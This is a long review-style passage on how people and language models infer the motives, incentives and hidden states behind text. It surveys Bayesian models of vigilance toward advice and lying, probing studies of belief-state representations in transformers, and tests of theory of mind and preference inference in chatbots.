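### Advice from people who stand to gain

Speaking is an action too, so a listener can reason backwards from a recommendation to the motive behind it. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths, in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, model a speaker who cares partly about the listener and partly about themselves. If the listener takes action a, the speaker values the result at

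R_joint(a) = λ R_L(a) + (1 − λ) R_S(a)

R_L is the listener's reward, R_S is the speaker's, and λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for pure selfishness to 1 for pure altruism. The speaker chooses an utterance u by a softmax rule:

P_S(u | R_S, R_L, λ) ∝ exp{β Σₐ R_joint(a) π(a | u)}

Here π(a | u) is the probability that a naive listener, who takes advice at face value, does a after hearing u. A vigilant listener inverts this rule to estimate what the advice is worth to them:

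P(R_L | u) ∝ P_S(u | R_S, R_L, λ) P(R_S) P(R_L) P(λ)

Suppose a shopper is choosing between blenders X and Y, and either is equally likely to suit them better. The better one is worth 1 to the shopper and the other 0. A speaker recommends X, for which they may earn a commission also worth 1. Let β be 4, and let naive listeners always do as they are told (all of these figures are invented). With a commission and λ = 0.5, a speaker who knows X is better gets a joint reward of 1 from recommending X and 0 from recommending Y, so they recommend X 98 per cent of the time. If Y is better, both recommendations bring 0.5 and the speaker might as well toss a coin. The probability that X is better, given the recommendation, is 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.5), or about 0.66. The same calculation fills in the rest:

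| Speaker's benevolence | No commission | Commission on X |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| λ = 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The commission makes the half-selfish speaker's advice much less informative, because the speaker may have made the recommendation to earn the commission. It barely affects how informative the benevolent speaker's advice is, and a purely selfish speaker's advice is uninformative with or without it.

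Oktar and colleagues tested these predictions on 626 adults in the United States. In one scenario, a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner recommends a credit card and earns a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants rated whether the card was a much better choice for them than other cards. Other participants judged advice about houses or medicines. Across the 16 combinations in each scenario, the model's average predictions had correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 with the average human ratings.

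A cruder rule, which subtracts the speaker's incentive from their benevolence, explained 31.9 per cent of the variation in the ratings, about as much as the Bayesian model's 31.7 per cent. The Bayesian model was better only at predicting how much a larger bonus would change people's minds for each kind of speaker.

The second experiment, with 555 people, separated the two explanations by linking the speaker's and listener's rewards. For example, the two split the referral bonus, so a larger bonus also benefited the listener, and people's ratings rose with it. The Bayesian model, extended to allow for linked rewards, correlated with average ratings at 0.96 in every scenario. The subtraction rule predicted the opposite trend, with correlations of −0.59, −0.21 and −0.49.

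People evidently don't discount every incentive automatically. But they could be switching between two simple rules, adding the incentive when interests align and subtracting it when they don't. The researchers also explained the link to participants beforehand and excluded 83 who didn't understand it, so the experiment is better evidence of what people do once they understand the incentives than of whether they would notice them unprompted.

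The model leaves out competence, because its speaker always knows which option is better for the listener. It also does not separately represent honesty, meaning whether the speaker says anything they believe to be false. In the model, a recommendation against the listener's interests results from low benevolence and a high incentive.

### Speakers who anticipate the listener

The speaker in this model expects a naive audience, but a liar usually has to plan for suspicion. Suppose a player tosses a fair coin ten times in private and earns more for each head they report. Reporting ten heads would pay the most, but that result occurs only once in 1,024 attempts on average, so a listener is likely to challenge it. Reporting seven heads pays less but is much easier to believe.

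Oey, Schachner and Vul (2022), in *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents*, model this kind of game. A sender who knows the true state k reports r, and a receiver either accepts the report or challenges it. The receiver's expected value for a challenge is proportional to

Σₖ U(challenge; r, k) × P(sender reports r | k) × P(k)

U is the receiver's payoff, which is good for catching a lie and bad for a false accusation. The other two factors are a likelihood and a prior, as in Bayes' rule. The sender weighs the gain from each possible report against the chance that the receiver challenges it. Each calculation depends on the other, and between opponents the reasoning can become circular. Oey and colleagues avoid this by having each player assume that the opponent may reason to any of several depths, with probabilities from a Poisson distribution.

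Simpler accounts make different predictions. If people merely dislike telling big lies, they should exaggerate only a little, whoever is listening. If they think receivers challenge at random, they should tell the biggest lie every time. In the first experiment, the size of people's lies and the claims they challenged depended on the players' goals and on how common each outcome was. In the second, senders tailored lies to what their audience believed about the world, even when they knew those beliefs were wrong. The second result is stronger evidence for social reasoning, because senders who considered only what they themselves found plausible would have had no reason to tailor their lies this way. Receivers' reasoning may still not help them much, since many earlier studies found that people are close to chance at detecting lies.

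A speaker who can predict a listener's inferences can also mislead without lying. Listeners who hear that "some" early blenders had a faulty lid usually infer that most did not, since a cooperative speaker would otherwise have said "most". Linguists call this inference an implicature. If nearly every lid was faulty, a promoter who says "some" is telling the truth but leaves these listeners with a false belief, which they would have avoided by taking "some" literally. Franke, Dulcinati and Pouscoulous point out in *Strategies of Deception* that any systematic inference from an assumption of cooperation could also be used to deceive. In earlier experiments reviewed by Oey and colleagues, senders generally preferred misleading to outright lying, but became uninformative when receivers were suspicious.

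Listeners can defend themselves by asking what the speaker would have said with a better case. Suppose a promoter's only praise for a blender is that it comes in three colours. If promoters give only this praise for 20 per cent of good blenders and 60 per cent of bad ones, it lowers the probability that the blender is good from 50 to 25 per cent. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) predicts that weak evidence will backfire in this way only if the listener expects the speaker to present the strongest evidence available. In the paper's experiment, some participants expected speakers to choose strongly persuasive evidence and others expected them to be informative but neutral, so the same statement can reasonably move two listeners in opposite directions.

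Giving too many reasons may also make a listener suspicious. Pulapura, Rohde and colleagues argue that when a speaker justifies a claim more than it seems to need, a listener may infer that the speaker expected disagreement. A model that added up the reasons without accounting for why the speaker gave them would only assign the claim a higher probability.

### Agreement with people and agreement with Bayes' rule

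Researchers can compare a language model's inferences with human judgments or with the posterior from a rational model. These two standards are not interchangeable, despite the high correlations between them in these experiments.

Part of the agreement between the models and participants comes from fitting. Oktar and colleagues chose three of their model's parameters, including one that rescales benevolence, to match participants' answers in the first experiment. Ying and colleagues fitted the thresholds for words such as "might" in the same way. Averaging over participants also increases the agreement. In the first vigilance experiment, the mean correlation between the model and a single participant was 0.60, and 15 per cent of participants showed no positive correlation. A language model could match the average rating closely without reasoning as any one person does.

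People also depart systematically from the models. Ying and colleagues suggest that people adjust the meaning of words like "might" to the context, consider whether a belief is justified before calling it knowledge, and don't work out every logical implication. Copying these habits would raise a language model's score against people but lower its score against LaBToM.

The rational model may be wrong about how people act. Baker and colleagues left five of 78 scenes out of their food-truck analysis, in which the agent's route made no sense for a rational agent. They also suggest that people may expect others to be more rational than they are. If so, a model of rational agents could describe observers well but the people they observe badly. The models can also assign probability only to the goals their designers supply, so if the right motive is missing, Bayes' rule divides the probability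 among wrong ones. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) notes that researchers often have to define the possible hypotheses by hand, and proposes using a language model to generate them.

A wrong prior can also make both standards misleading. If shoppers overestimate how many glowing reviews promoters write, a language model that shares their prior can agree with the shoppers and with a rational model that uses the same prior, yet still be badly calibrated about who writes the reviews.

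Next-token training can reward either the accurate estimate or the shoppers' estimate, depending on whose words come next. A model predicts the rest of the review best with the accurate estimate, but it predicts a suspicious shopper's comment below the review better if it can also anticipate that shopper's estimate.

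## Small models trained on text from known hidden sources

Nobody knows exactly how many glowing reviews come from promoters, so nobody can calculate the exact posterior a language model should have after processing one. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model from scratch on text from a source they invent, a small random process with hidden states. They use Bayes' rule to calculate the correct posterior over those states at every token, then compare it with the model's activations, the vectors it computes as it processes the text. This is the cleanest test available because the prior and likelihoods are known exactly and the model has no other training text from which to copy an answer.

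### Beliefs as points in a triangle

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used hidden Markov models, the same kind of process as in Xie and colleagues' theory. Their main source has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. Each state favours a different letter, and the source stays in its current state 90 per cent of the time. For each letter x, a matrix T(x) gives the probability of emitting x while moving from any one state to any other. An observer whose beliefs about the current state form the row vector η updates them on seeing x:

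η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) 1)

Here 1 is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability of seeing x, and dividing by it makes the new beliefs sum to 1.

Under the paper's transition probabilities, an observer who starts by assigning probability one third to each state updates to 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075 after seeing an A. A second A raises the first probability to 0.97. If a B follows the first A instead, the probabilities become 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05.

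Three probabilities that sum to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle, called a simplex. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents equal probability for all three. The beliefs that an observer of this source can reach form a fractal inside the triangle, so the theory's prediction is unusually specific.

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer, with a residual stream of 64 numbers, to predict the next letter. They then used linear regression to fit

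b ≈ W a + c

where a is the residual stream, b is the correct belief state, and W and c are the same for every input. The fitted points reproduced the fractal, which had emerged gradually during training. A fit on 20 per cent of the inputs also worked on the remaining 80 per cent. When the researchers paired each input with the wrong belief state, the regression sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so the method does not produce a fractal from just any activations.

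For this source, however, the beliefs and the next-letter probabilities are linear functions of each other, so a network that represented only its own predictions would contain the same triangle. Shai and colleagues' second source separates beliefs from predictions. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ, and starts again. An observer has to work out where in the cycle the source is, and can reach 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit.

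The network still represented these belief states differently. Distances between them in its activations matched the distances between the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.95. (R² is the share of variation a fit explains, so 1 is perfect.) For distances between next-bit predictions, the R² was only 0.31. No single layer contained the whole pattern, so the researchers could find it only by joining the vectors from all the layers.

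A network can benefit from keeping distinctions that don't affect the next token, because they may affect a later one. For example, a reviewer's motive may have no effect on the next word but still strongly affect the last line of the review. A probe of only the final layer could therefore miss a motive that the model was tracking.

Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses the beliefs they found in it. They suggest that the theory might extend to people by treating each user in the training data as a separate source that never turns into another. A model would then have to infer both which source is writing and what state that source is in. Each of their own networks learned from only one source, so it only had to infer the source's state.

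### Several hidden variables at once

Authors differ in their goals, competence and honesty, so a model may need to track several hidden variables at once. For five variables with three values each, a full joint posterior takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers, while five separate posteriors take 5 × 2 = 10.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether a transformer learns a joint or a factored representation. They ran five independent processes in parallel and merged their outputs into single tokens from a vocabulary of 432, so that nothing in the text marked the parts. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the final activations. The five processes occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces, so changing the belief about one would barely affect the beliefs about the others. Larger networks gave similar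 results, even though they had ample room for the joint representation.

Keeping a separate posterior for each variable loses no information if the variables stay independent given the evidence, but evidence about people often makes them dependent. Suppose that a fifth of reviewers are selling something, that a fifth (independently) know nothing about blenders, and that a bad blender gets glowing reviews from exactly these people. Given a glowing review of a bad blender, the probability that the reviewer is selling something is 0.2 / 0.36, or about 0.56, and the probability that the reviewer knows nothing about blenders is the same. The probability that both are true is 0.04 / 0.36, or about 0.11, but multiplying the two separate posteriors would give 0.31.

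The researchers created correlations between their hidden variables by replacing some tokens with random ones. The networks still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With 20 per cent of tokens replaced, they stayed close to this compressed solution even though it made their predictions worse. With more noise, they later used more dimensions. If large language models have the same bias, they might hold reasonable separate estimates of a reviewer's competence and honesty but fail to represent that when one explains the review, the other is less needed to explain it. This is a guess, since the experiment didn't involve competence or honesty.

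### Two agents responding to each other

Letters, interviews and arguments have two authors, each reacting to the other. *Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) presents a minimal model of such an exchange, made of two automata with hidden memory states. Each automaton receives the other's latest symbol, then emits a symbol and updates its memory with fixed probabilities. The paper proves that if an observer sees everything both automata emit and starts with independent beliefs about them, those beliefs stay independent, so the observer can keep a separate belief state for each automaton.

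Linear probes on the last layer of a four-layer transformer trained on eight-step exchanges recovered the correct belief state for each agent with an R² of at least 0.992. When the researchers swapped the agents' roles, probes on the untrained network already reached at least 0.83, because even random weights pass on information about which symbols have appeared. Training removed nearly all of the remaining error.

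Patching gives stronger evidence. Ehrlich and colleagues edited the residual stream, replacing the belief about one agent with one from an unrelated sequence and leaving the belief about the other agent unchanged. The edit closed about 98 per cent of the gap between the network's original prediction and the one Bayes' rule gives for the combined beliefs.

When the researchers edited a belief to move it halfway towards its replacement, the network's new prediction closely matched the Bayesian prediction for the halfway belief. The predictions for the original and replacement beliefs were both at least 16 times farther from the network's prediction, measured by KL divergence. A network that stored only a label for the most likely state would not respond in this graded way.

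The method failed with some automata. In two pairs that included a different kind of automaton, three of the four edits closed 69 to 90 per cent of the gap, and the fourth moved the prediction farther from the target. The researchers do not know why.

Hiding one side of the exchange also makes the inference harder. For another pair of automata, the correct beliefs occupied about 8 dimensions when the observer saw both agents' symbols and about 22 when it saw only one agent's. The trained networks also needed more dimensions when one side was hidden, 27 or 28 on average instead of 16. Similarly, someone who reads only one side of a correspondence has to infer what the writer was replying to as well as what the writer wants.

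Calling these automata "agents" overstates what they contain. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any two intertwined sequences can be described as two agents responding to each other, so a separate belief state for each sequence is no evidence that either source has goals.

### A variable planted in natural-looking text

All of these sources emit a few arbitrary symbols, whereas an author's motive is only one of many influences on a sentence, along with grammar and topic. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, came closer to ordinary writing by using one language model to write the training text for another.

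The teacher was Gemma-2-2B, a small base model from Google. Jerpelea used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activations into many features, to choose eight unrelated directions in the teacher's residual stream. As the teacher generated text, Jerpelea steered it along one of these directions at every token. The active direction was the planted variable, which stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring, so it changed about every 20 tokens. This produced 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each, in fairly ordinary prose, with a secret label on every token recording the active direction.

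Jerpelea made each token depend only on the visible text and the current direction, which keeps the correct posterior computable. An ideal observer who knows the ring and has access to the teacher updates the probability b of each direction j by

bₜ(j) ∝ Σᵢ bₜ₋₁(i) T(i, j) pⱼ(xₜ | earlier text)

T(i, j) is the probability of moving from direction i to direction j, and pⱼ is the probability that the teacher writes token xₜ when steered along j. The student, a transformer with 110 million parameters, was trained only on the text, without access to the labels or the teacher.

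Each token provides about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the planted variable. The direction typically stays the same for 20 tokens, which together provide 1 to 2 nats, but identifying one of eight equally likely directions takes ln 8, or about 2.1 nats. Even the ideal observer identifies the current direction correctly only 76.2 per cent of the time.

A linear probe on the student's best layer predicted the ideal posterior with an R² of 0.49, and its top choice was correct 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. The student had evidently learned to track a hidden variable from faint evidence in the prose, though its estimate was much noisier than the ideal one.

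A control experiment suggests that much of the 0.49 does not depend on the student having learned the ring. Jerpelea trained a second student on text steered along the same eight directions, with the same chance of keeping the current direction, but with jumps to any of the other seven instead of only to neighbours. This student had no opportunity to learn the ring, yet a probe on its activations still reached an R² of 0.41 on the original documents and identified the right direction 52 per cent of the time.

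Most of the match with the ideal posterior therefore requires only that the student recognise how each direction affects the text. After enough tokens in one state, that evidence is enough to identify the state, whatever the observer expected beforehand. Jerpelea attributes the remaining 0.08 to the first student's knowledge of which direction tends to follow which. The two students' scores are the same before the variable's first change, when knowing the ring doesn't help, which supports this explanation.

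The control student may still do Bayesian inference well, with a posterior that suits the text it trained on. But its score shows that a fairly high R² doesn't prove that a model has the right prior. Similarly, a model that had learned what promotional writing looks like, but not how common promoters are, could produce estimates that correlate well with the correct posterior.

The students differ more clearly in how they arrange the eight directions internally. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each direction, using only the stretch before the first change because traces of earlier states could create a false ring. Eight points can be ordered on a ring in 2,520 ways. The true order fitted the first student's averages better than any other, but ranked somewhere in the middle for the control student. The ring accounted for only 38 per cent of the variation between the first student's averages,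 so it was not the main way that student organised them. Jerpelea did not edit the student's activations, so the experiment does not show whether the estimate influences its predictions.

The planted variable was also probably easier to track than many motives. In the blender shop example, whose figures are invented, ignoring the author raised the loss by less than 0.0005 nats per token, at most a hundredth of the planted variable's contribution.

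### Inferring a common cause in a new setting

A model that has learned to spot promoters of blenders might or might not recognise promoters of mattresses. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, studied a very simple version of this problem. Their text consists of groups of three symbols in random order. One symbol shows a cause with two possible values, and the other two show effects, each of which matches the cause with probability p. The evidence from one effect is

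λ = log [p / (1 − p)]

Two effects that agree add up to 2λ, and two that disagree cancel out. With p = 0.8, one effect makes the matching cause 80 per cent probable, and two that agree make it 94 per cent probable.

There were three settings, each with its own symbols and its own value of p. In one setting, the researchers never trained the networks to predict the cause from both effects. The 45 networks, each with 4,051 parameters, still did far better there than a random baseline. After one effect, their log odds for the cause were close to λ. After two effects that agreed, the log odds rose further but fell short of 2λ, so the networks carried the inference over to the new setting but updated too little.

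Probing a model for a posterior can mislead, because the result can depend on where the probe is placed. In these networks, the attention step averages the vectors for the two effects, so the average shows which value the evidence favours, or that it favours neither, but not how much evidence there is. A later normalisation step makes the signal larger when two effects have appeared. A probe placed before that step would find a crude three-way label, though the network's output is close to a proper posterior.

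Mohammadpour and Franke also edited the model's internal estimate of the cause. If the edit raises the probability of the cause to 0.9, and p, the probability that an effect matches the cause, is 0.8, then the matching value of an effect that has not yet appeared should have a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Across a range of edits, predictions for the cause and the missing effect changed together roughly according to this rule. This is good evidence that one internal quantity drives both predictions.

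Except in the withheld cases, the cause itself appeared as one of the three symbols, and the networks trained on it. Readers of reviews rarely have this advantage, because few promoters mention that they are promoters.

### From toy networks to pretrained models

Large pretrained models may be able to form such beliefs from a prompt alone. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six open language models, the largest with about 9 billion parameters, on sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. Each language model had to infer the source's rules and current hidden state at the same time.

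The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. In the last 5,000 letters, linear probes recovered the correct belief state with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the source. For two of the four families of sources, the activations contained more information about the beliefs than the correct next-letter probabilities did, so the models represented more than their next-letter predictions.

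Qwen3.5-9B, the largest of the six models, typically predicted only about as well as a rule that uses just the last three to five letters. Small readouts trained on the models' inner layers usually predicted better than the models themselves, so a model can apparently hold more information about a source than its predictions reflect.

Balcells and colleagues then replaced the belief state at the last ten positions. The models' predictions shifted towards those implied by the new belief, but inserting an unrelated belief did not cause that shift. However, a belief state includes the next-letter probabilities, and changing those alone could explain the effect on the next letter. The researchers leave open whether the rest of the belief influences later predictions.

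Models can pick up simpler sources sooner. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Llama 3.2 needed on the order of 100 numbers to learn the distribution they came from. When the average later jumped from 300 to 700, the model's activations reflected the change.

These prompts are still artificial. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for similar triangles in Gemma-2-9B as it read ordinary web text, where nobody knows the correct beliefs. Levinson found 13 promising groups of features and tested whether position in the triangle predicted the next token better than any single feature. Five groups passed at least one of two tests, while none of three random groups did. Only one group also showed a convincing effect when Levinson used position in the triangle to steer the model. That group seemed to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person.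 It passed the prediction test only near the corners of its triangle, where a single possibility dominates, and failed in the interior, where a mixture of beliefs would matter most.

Levinson labelled the corners of one group instructional, promotional and metadata, which makes it the closest of the 13 to the difference between a buyer and a promoter. It failed both prediction tests, and steering with it worked less well than steering with any of the random groups. These results don't rule out a posterior over motives elsewhere in the model, since Levinson examined only one layer with one set of features.

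### Hidden states without motives

The hidden states in these experiments are positions in an automaton or directions in which a researcher pushed a teacher model. They have no beliefs about the world and no interest in what a reader concludes. An automaton emits symbols with the same probabilities regardless of what an observer has inferred, whereas the senders in Oey and colleagues' lying game adjusted their reports to what the receiver would believe. The experiments show that next-token training can produce a good posterior over a hidden source, but they only test sources that don't try to conceal anything.

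Some experiments come a little closer to human authors. For instance, models trained on chess games learn from players of varying skill. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), a transformer learned to predict the behaviour of agents pursuing a series of subgoals in a grid world, without labels for the subgoals. Linear probes identified the current subgoal with about 30 per cent accuracy in the early layers and about 50 per cent from the middle of the network onward. These subgoals are goals in a limited sense, and the network tracked them only roughly.

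*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) comes closest to studying honesty. It describes a small transformer that first memorised facts from artificial data and later developed a linear signal for whether statements were true. The paper proposes that the network infers truthfulness as a latent variable behind the text. This signal could help predict whether the next statement will be true, but it would track the truth of statements rather than the honesty of their author.

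## Tests of goal and motive inference in written scenarios

The hidden sources in those training experiments had no motives. To study motives, researchers usually describe people to a fully trained chatbot and ask it questions, often adapting experiments that psychologists first ran on volunteers. Most of these experiments measure the chatbot's answers, so they reveal less about its internal state or how it predicts text.

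### Deliberate advice and secretly observed answers

A vigilant listener treats what someone chooses to tell them differently from what they find out without that person's help. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested this in a two-player game. Both players look at pictures of coloured circles and report how many more are blue than yellow. Player 1 gets easy pictures. Player 2 gets harder ones with the same answers, guesses, and then sees a number from Player 1. The number is either advice that Player 1 chose to send or Player 1's actual answer, which Player 2 saw by spying. Player 2 can then change the guess.

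Like people, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both moved their guesses further towards spied answers than towards advice. They also moved their guesses further when a correct answer by either player earned money for both than when only the better player earned money.

The models' shifts were less similar to people's in size. When the models reasoned in writing before answering, they moved more than 60 per cent of the way to Player 1's number in three of four cases. People moved 34 per cent of the way towards advice and 37 per cent towards spied answers.

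This was an easy test because the instructions told Player 2 that advice did not have to be honest and that spying always revealed Player 1's real guess, so the models only had to act on this difference without discovering it themselves.

### Speakers who differ in benevolence and incentive

In their second experiment, Wu and colleagues gave ten language models the scenarios from Oktar and colleagues' vigilance study. In these scenarios, speakers give advice about credit cards, houses or medicines. The speakers differ in how close they are to the listener and in what they stand to earn.

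Each scenario had 16 combinations of speaker and incentive, and the model rated the quality of the offer from 0 to 100 for each one. In separate conversations, it rated how much each speaker cared about the listener and how much the speaker would value the money. In some prompts the speaker made the recommendation to the model, and in others to a user the model was assisting.

The researchers compared the quality ratings with human ratings and with the predictions of Oktar and colleagues' rational model, which infers a speaker's likely reasons for making a recommendation. The table gives average correlations across scenarios and prompts.

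| Model | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with the rational model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.943 | 0.911 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.941 | 0.845 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.925 | 0.788 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.922 | 0.876 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.861 | 0.705 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.712 | 0.716 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.643 | 0.326 |
| Llama 3.1-8B (small) | 0.701 | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.2-3B (small) | 0.550 | 0.349 |
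| Gemma 3-4B (small) | 0.266 | 0.288 |

The four large conventional models all correlated above 0.9 with people and above 0.78 with the rational model. The reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length before answering, did worse. DeepSeek-R1's average was low, but its correlation with the rational model was 0.793 when it received the advice itself and −0.141 when it assisted a user. It could evidently take a stranger's bonus into account, but did not do so reliably when the advice was for someone else. Wu and colleagues also limited the reasoning models to 750 tokens of output, which may have cut some of their reasoning short. The result is therefore only weak evidence that reasoning in general makes models less vigilant.

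The correlation with the rational model measures whether a language model's ratings are consistent with each other. Wu and colleagues fitted the rational model to each language model's own ratings of trust and incentive, so a model that trusted strangers more than romantic partners could still score well if it rated their advice accordingly. The comparison with people would probably reveal this mistake, but models also score higher on it if they depart from the rational model in the same ways people do. The four large models apparently share some of these departures, since they matched human ratings more closely than the rational model did, even when it used their own trust ratings. For GPT-4o, the two correlations were 0.943 and 0.929.

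Agreement with the rational model largely disappeared when Wu and colleagues replaced the scenarios with real advertisements, which the next section discusses.

### Predicting actions and explaining them

Inverse planning uses the same forward model to predict what people will do and to explain what they did. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o's explanations were consistent with its own predictions. (Theory of mind is the ability to reason about mental states.) A model with strange ideas about people could pass this test, as long as it used the same ideas for both prediction and explanation.

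The researchers invented a small setting called ContainerWorld. A character, Jason, stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has beliefs about the contents, and he likes at least one of the fruits. The researchers gave GPT-4o a description of each of the 243 combinations of contents, beliefs and tastes, and it predicted which container Jason would open. They took its probabilities from the tokens for "box" and "basket".

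MovieWorld is the same puzzle as ContainerWorld, but set at a foreign film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or both. Waiting replaces walking, and every ContainerWorld scene has an exact counterpart in MovieWorld.

In both worlds, GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with a model of human reasoning that took beliefs, desires and costs into account. But its predictions in one world correlated at only 0.48 with those for the matching scenes in the other. Some of the difference may be reasonable, since waiting an extra 85 minutes is a bigger sacrifice than walking 50 steps. Still, the correlation should have been much higher if GPT-4o was applying a single abstract theory of how people act.

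Muchovej and colleagues then reversed the questions, telling GPT-4o what the character did and asking for the missing beliefs, desires or both. They compared its answers with those obtained by applying Bayes' rule to its own action predictions.

Suppose Jason believes that the box holds only apples and the basket only oranges, and he walks to the basket. A model gives this walk a probability of 0.9 if he likes only oranges, 0.05 if he likes only apples and 0.05 if he likes both (these figures are invented). If the three preferences are equally likely beforehand, the model should give a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.9 that he likes only oranges. If it answered 0.5, it would fail this Bayesian evaluation, because that answer does not follow from its own predictions.

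The validity evaluation is more lenient. The researchers feed the inferred mental state back to the model and check whether the model then predicts the character's action. An inference such as "Jason likes only oranges" would pass regardless of the probability the model had assigned to it.

Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025) published an earlier version of the study, which includes detailed results for MovieWorld, in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025*. The table combines these results with the correlations between the two worlds.

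| | Beliefs | Desires | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between matching inferences in the two worlds | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Bayesian evaluation in MovieWorld (correlation) | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Validity evaluation in MovieWorld (share passed) | 81.1% | 83.5% | 88.9% |

GPT-4o's inferences about beliefs were similar in both worlds but almost unrelated to its action predictions. Its inferences about desires showed the opposite pattern. If GPT-4o had used a single forward model for all of its answers, both measures would have been high for beliefs and desires alike.

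Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's predictions and inferences are unrelated, which seems too strong given the correlation of 0.57 for desires. The validity scores are also better than they look, because 9 of the 54 questions about beliefs have no valid answer. In these, a character who likes both genres waits for the later film, and no belief about the programme would explain the wait. If all 54 count, a reasoner that followed the human model perfectly could pass at most 83 per cent of them, and GPT-4o passed 81 per cent. The Bayesian evaluation is more damaging. When many beliefs would explain an action equally well, a model can pass the validity evaluation by naming any one of them, but a posterior has to spread its probability over them all.

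GPT-4o is also an old model. Muchovej and colleagues tested only the May 2024 version, in November 2024. They expected other models to perform similarly, but newer models have done better on some related tasks.

### Whether inferences improve with evidence

The scenarios so far describe each person once. A posterior should usually become more accurate as evidence accumulates. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having language models recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and then learns which one the user preferred. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user has one of 624 possible sets of preferences about these features and never states them.

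The researchers compared the models with a program called the Bayesian Assistant, which starts by treating all 624 sets of preferences as equally likely and updates their probabilities after every choice. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations on new flights for some of the models. Guessing would be correct 33 per cent of the time.

| | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
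| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 37 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 58 |
| Human volunteers | 39 | 47 |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58 | 81 |

An earlier paper, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2024), *Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference over User Preference States?*, found that Gemma 2 did not improve with more information. In the larger study, five of the eight models gained at most three percentage points between the first and fifth rounds. Llama 3 70B was the main exception, and gained more than the volunteers. Neither asking models to reason step by step nor extending the task to 30 rounds helped much. Base models did not do meaningfully better, so post-training is probably not the main cause of the failure.

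When real people took the user's place, the original models made good recommendations after a single round but still did not improve over later rounds. Most people prefer cheaper flights, so a model can recommend well by assuming that every user does. A researcher who looked only at accuracy could mistake this prior for an inference about the individual.

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three of the smaller models in two ways. One version of each model learned from an "oracle" that always recommended the flight the user wanted. The other learned from the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, which were often wrong in the early rounds. The second method worked better. After five rounds, Gemma 2 9B reached 61 per cent when trained on the oracle's recommendations and 76 per cent when trained on the Bayesian Assistant's.

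A teacher that makes mistakes can be better than the oracle because the oracle's early answers depend on preferences that nobody could yet have inferred. The Bayesian Assistant's guesses depend only on the evidence so far, so a model that imitates them can learn how much to conclude from that evidence. The training also carried over to other tasks. After Gemma learned from the Bayesian Assistant on flights, its accuracy rose from 37 to 66 per cent at recommending hotels and from 54 to 73 per cent at recommending products in a simulated online shop.

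Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, used games in which players' choices reflect motives such as greed and risk aversion. In the social prediction game, several recent language models predicted players' actions almost as accurately as people did, but the models' accuracy did not improve over repeated rounds. In a second game, the models also failed to recognise a player's motive and use it to predict the same player's actions in a new context. The models could apparently predict what players in general would do without learning much about individual players.

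### Newer models in repeated games

GPT-5 has adapted to an opponent better than some other models. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had language models play repeated games against computer opponents. In one game, an employee chooses whether to work while an employer chooses whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as human participants when it played the employee. Given the same ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash all earned less.

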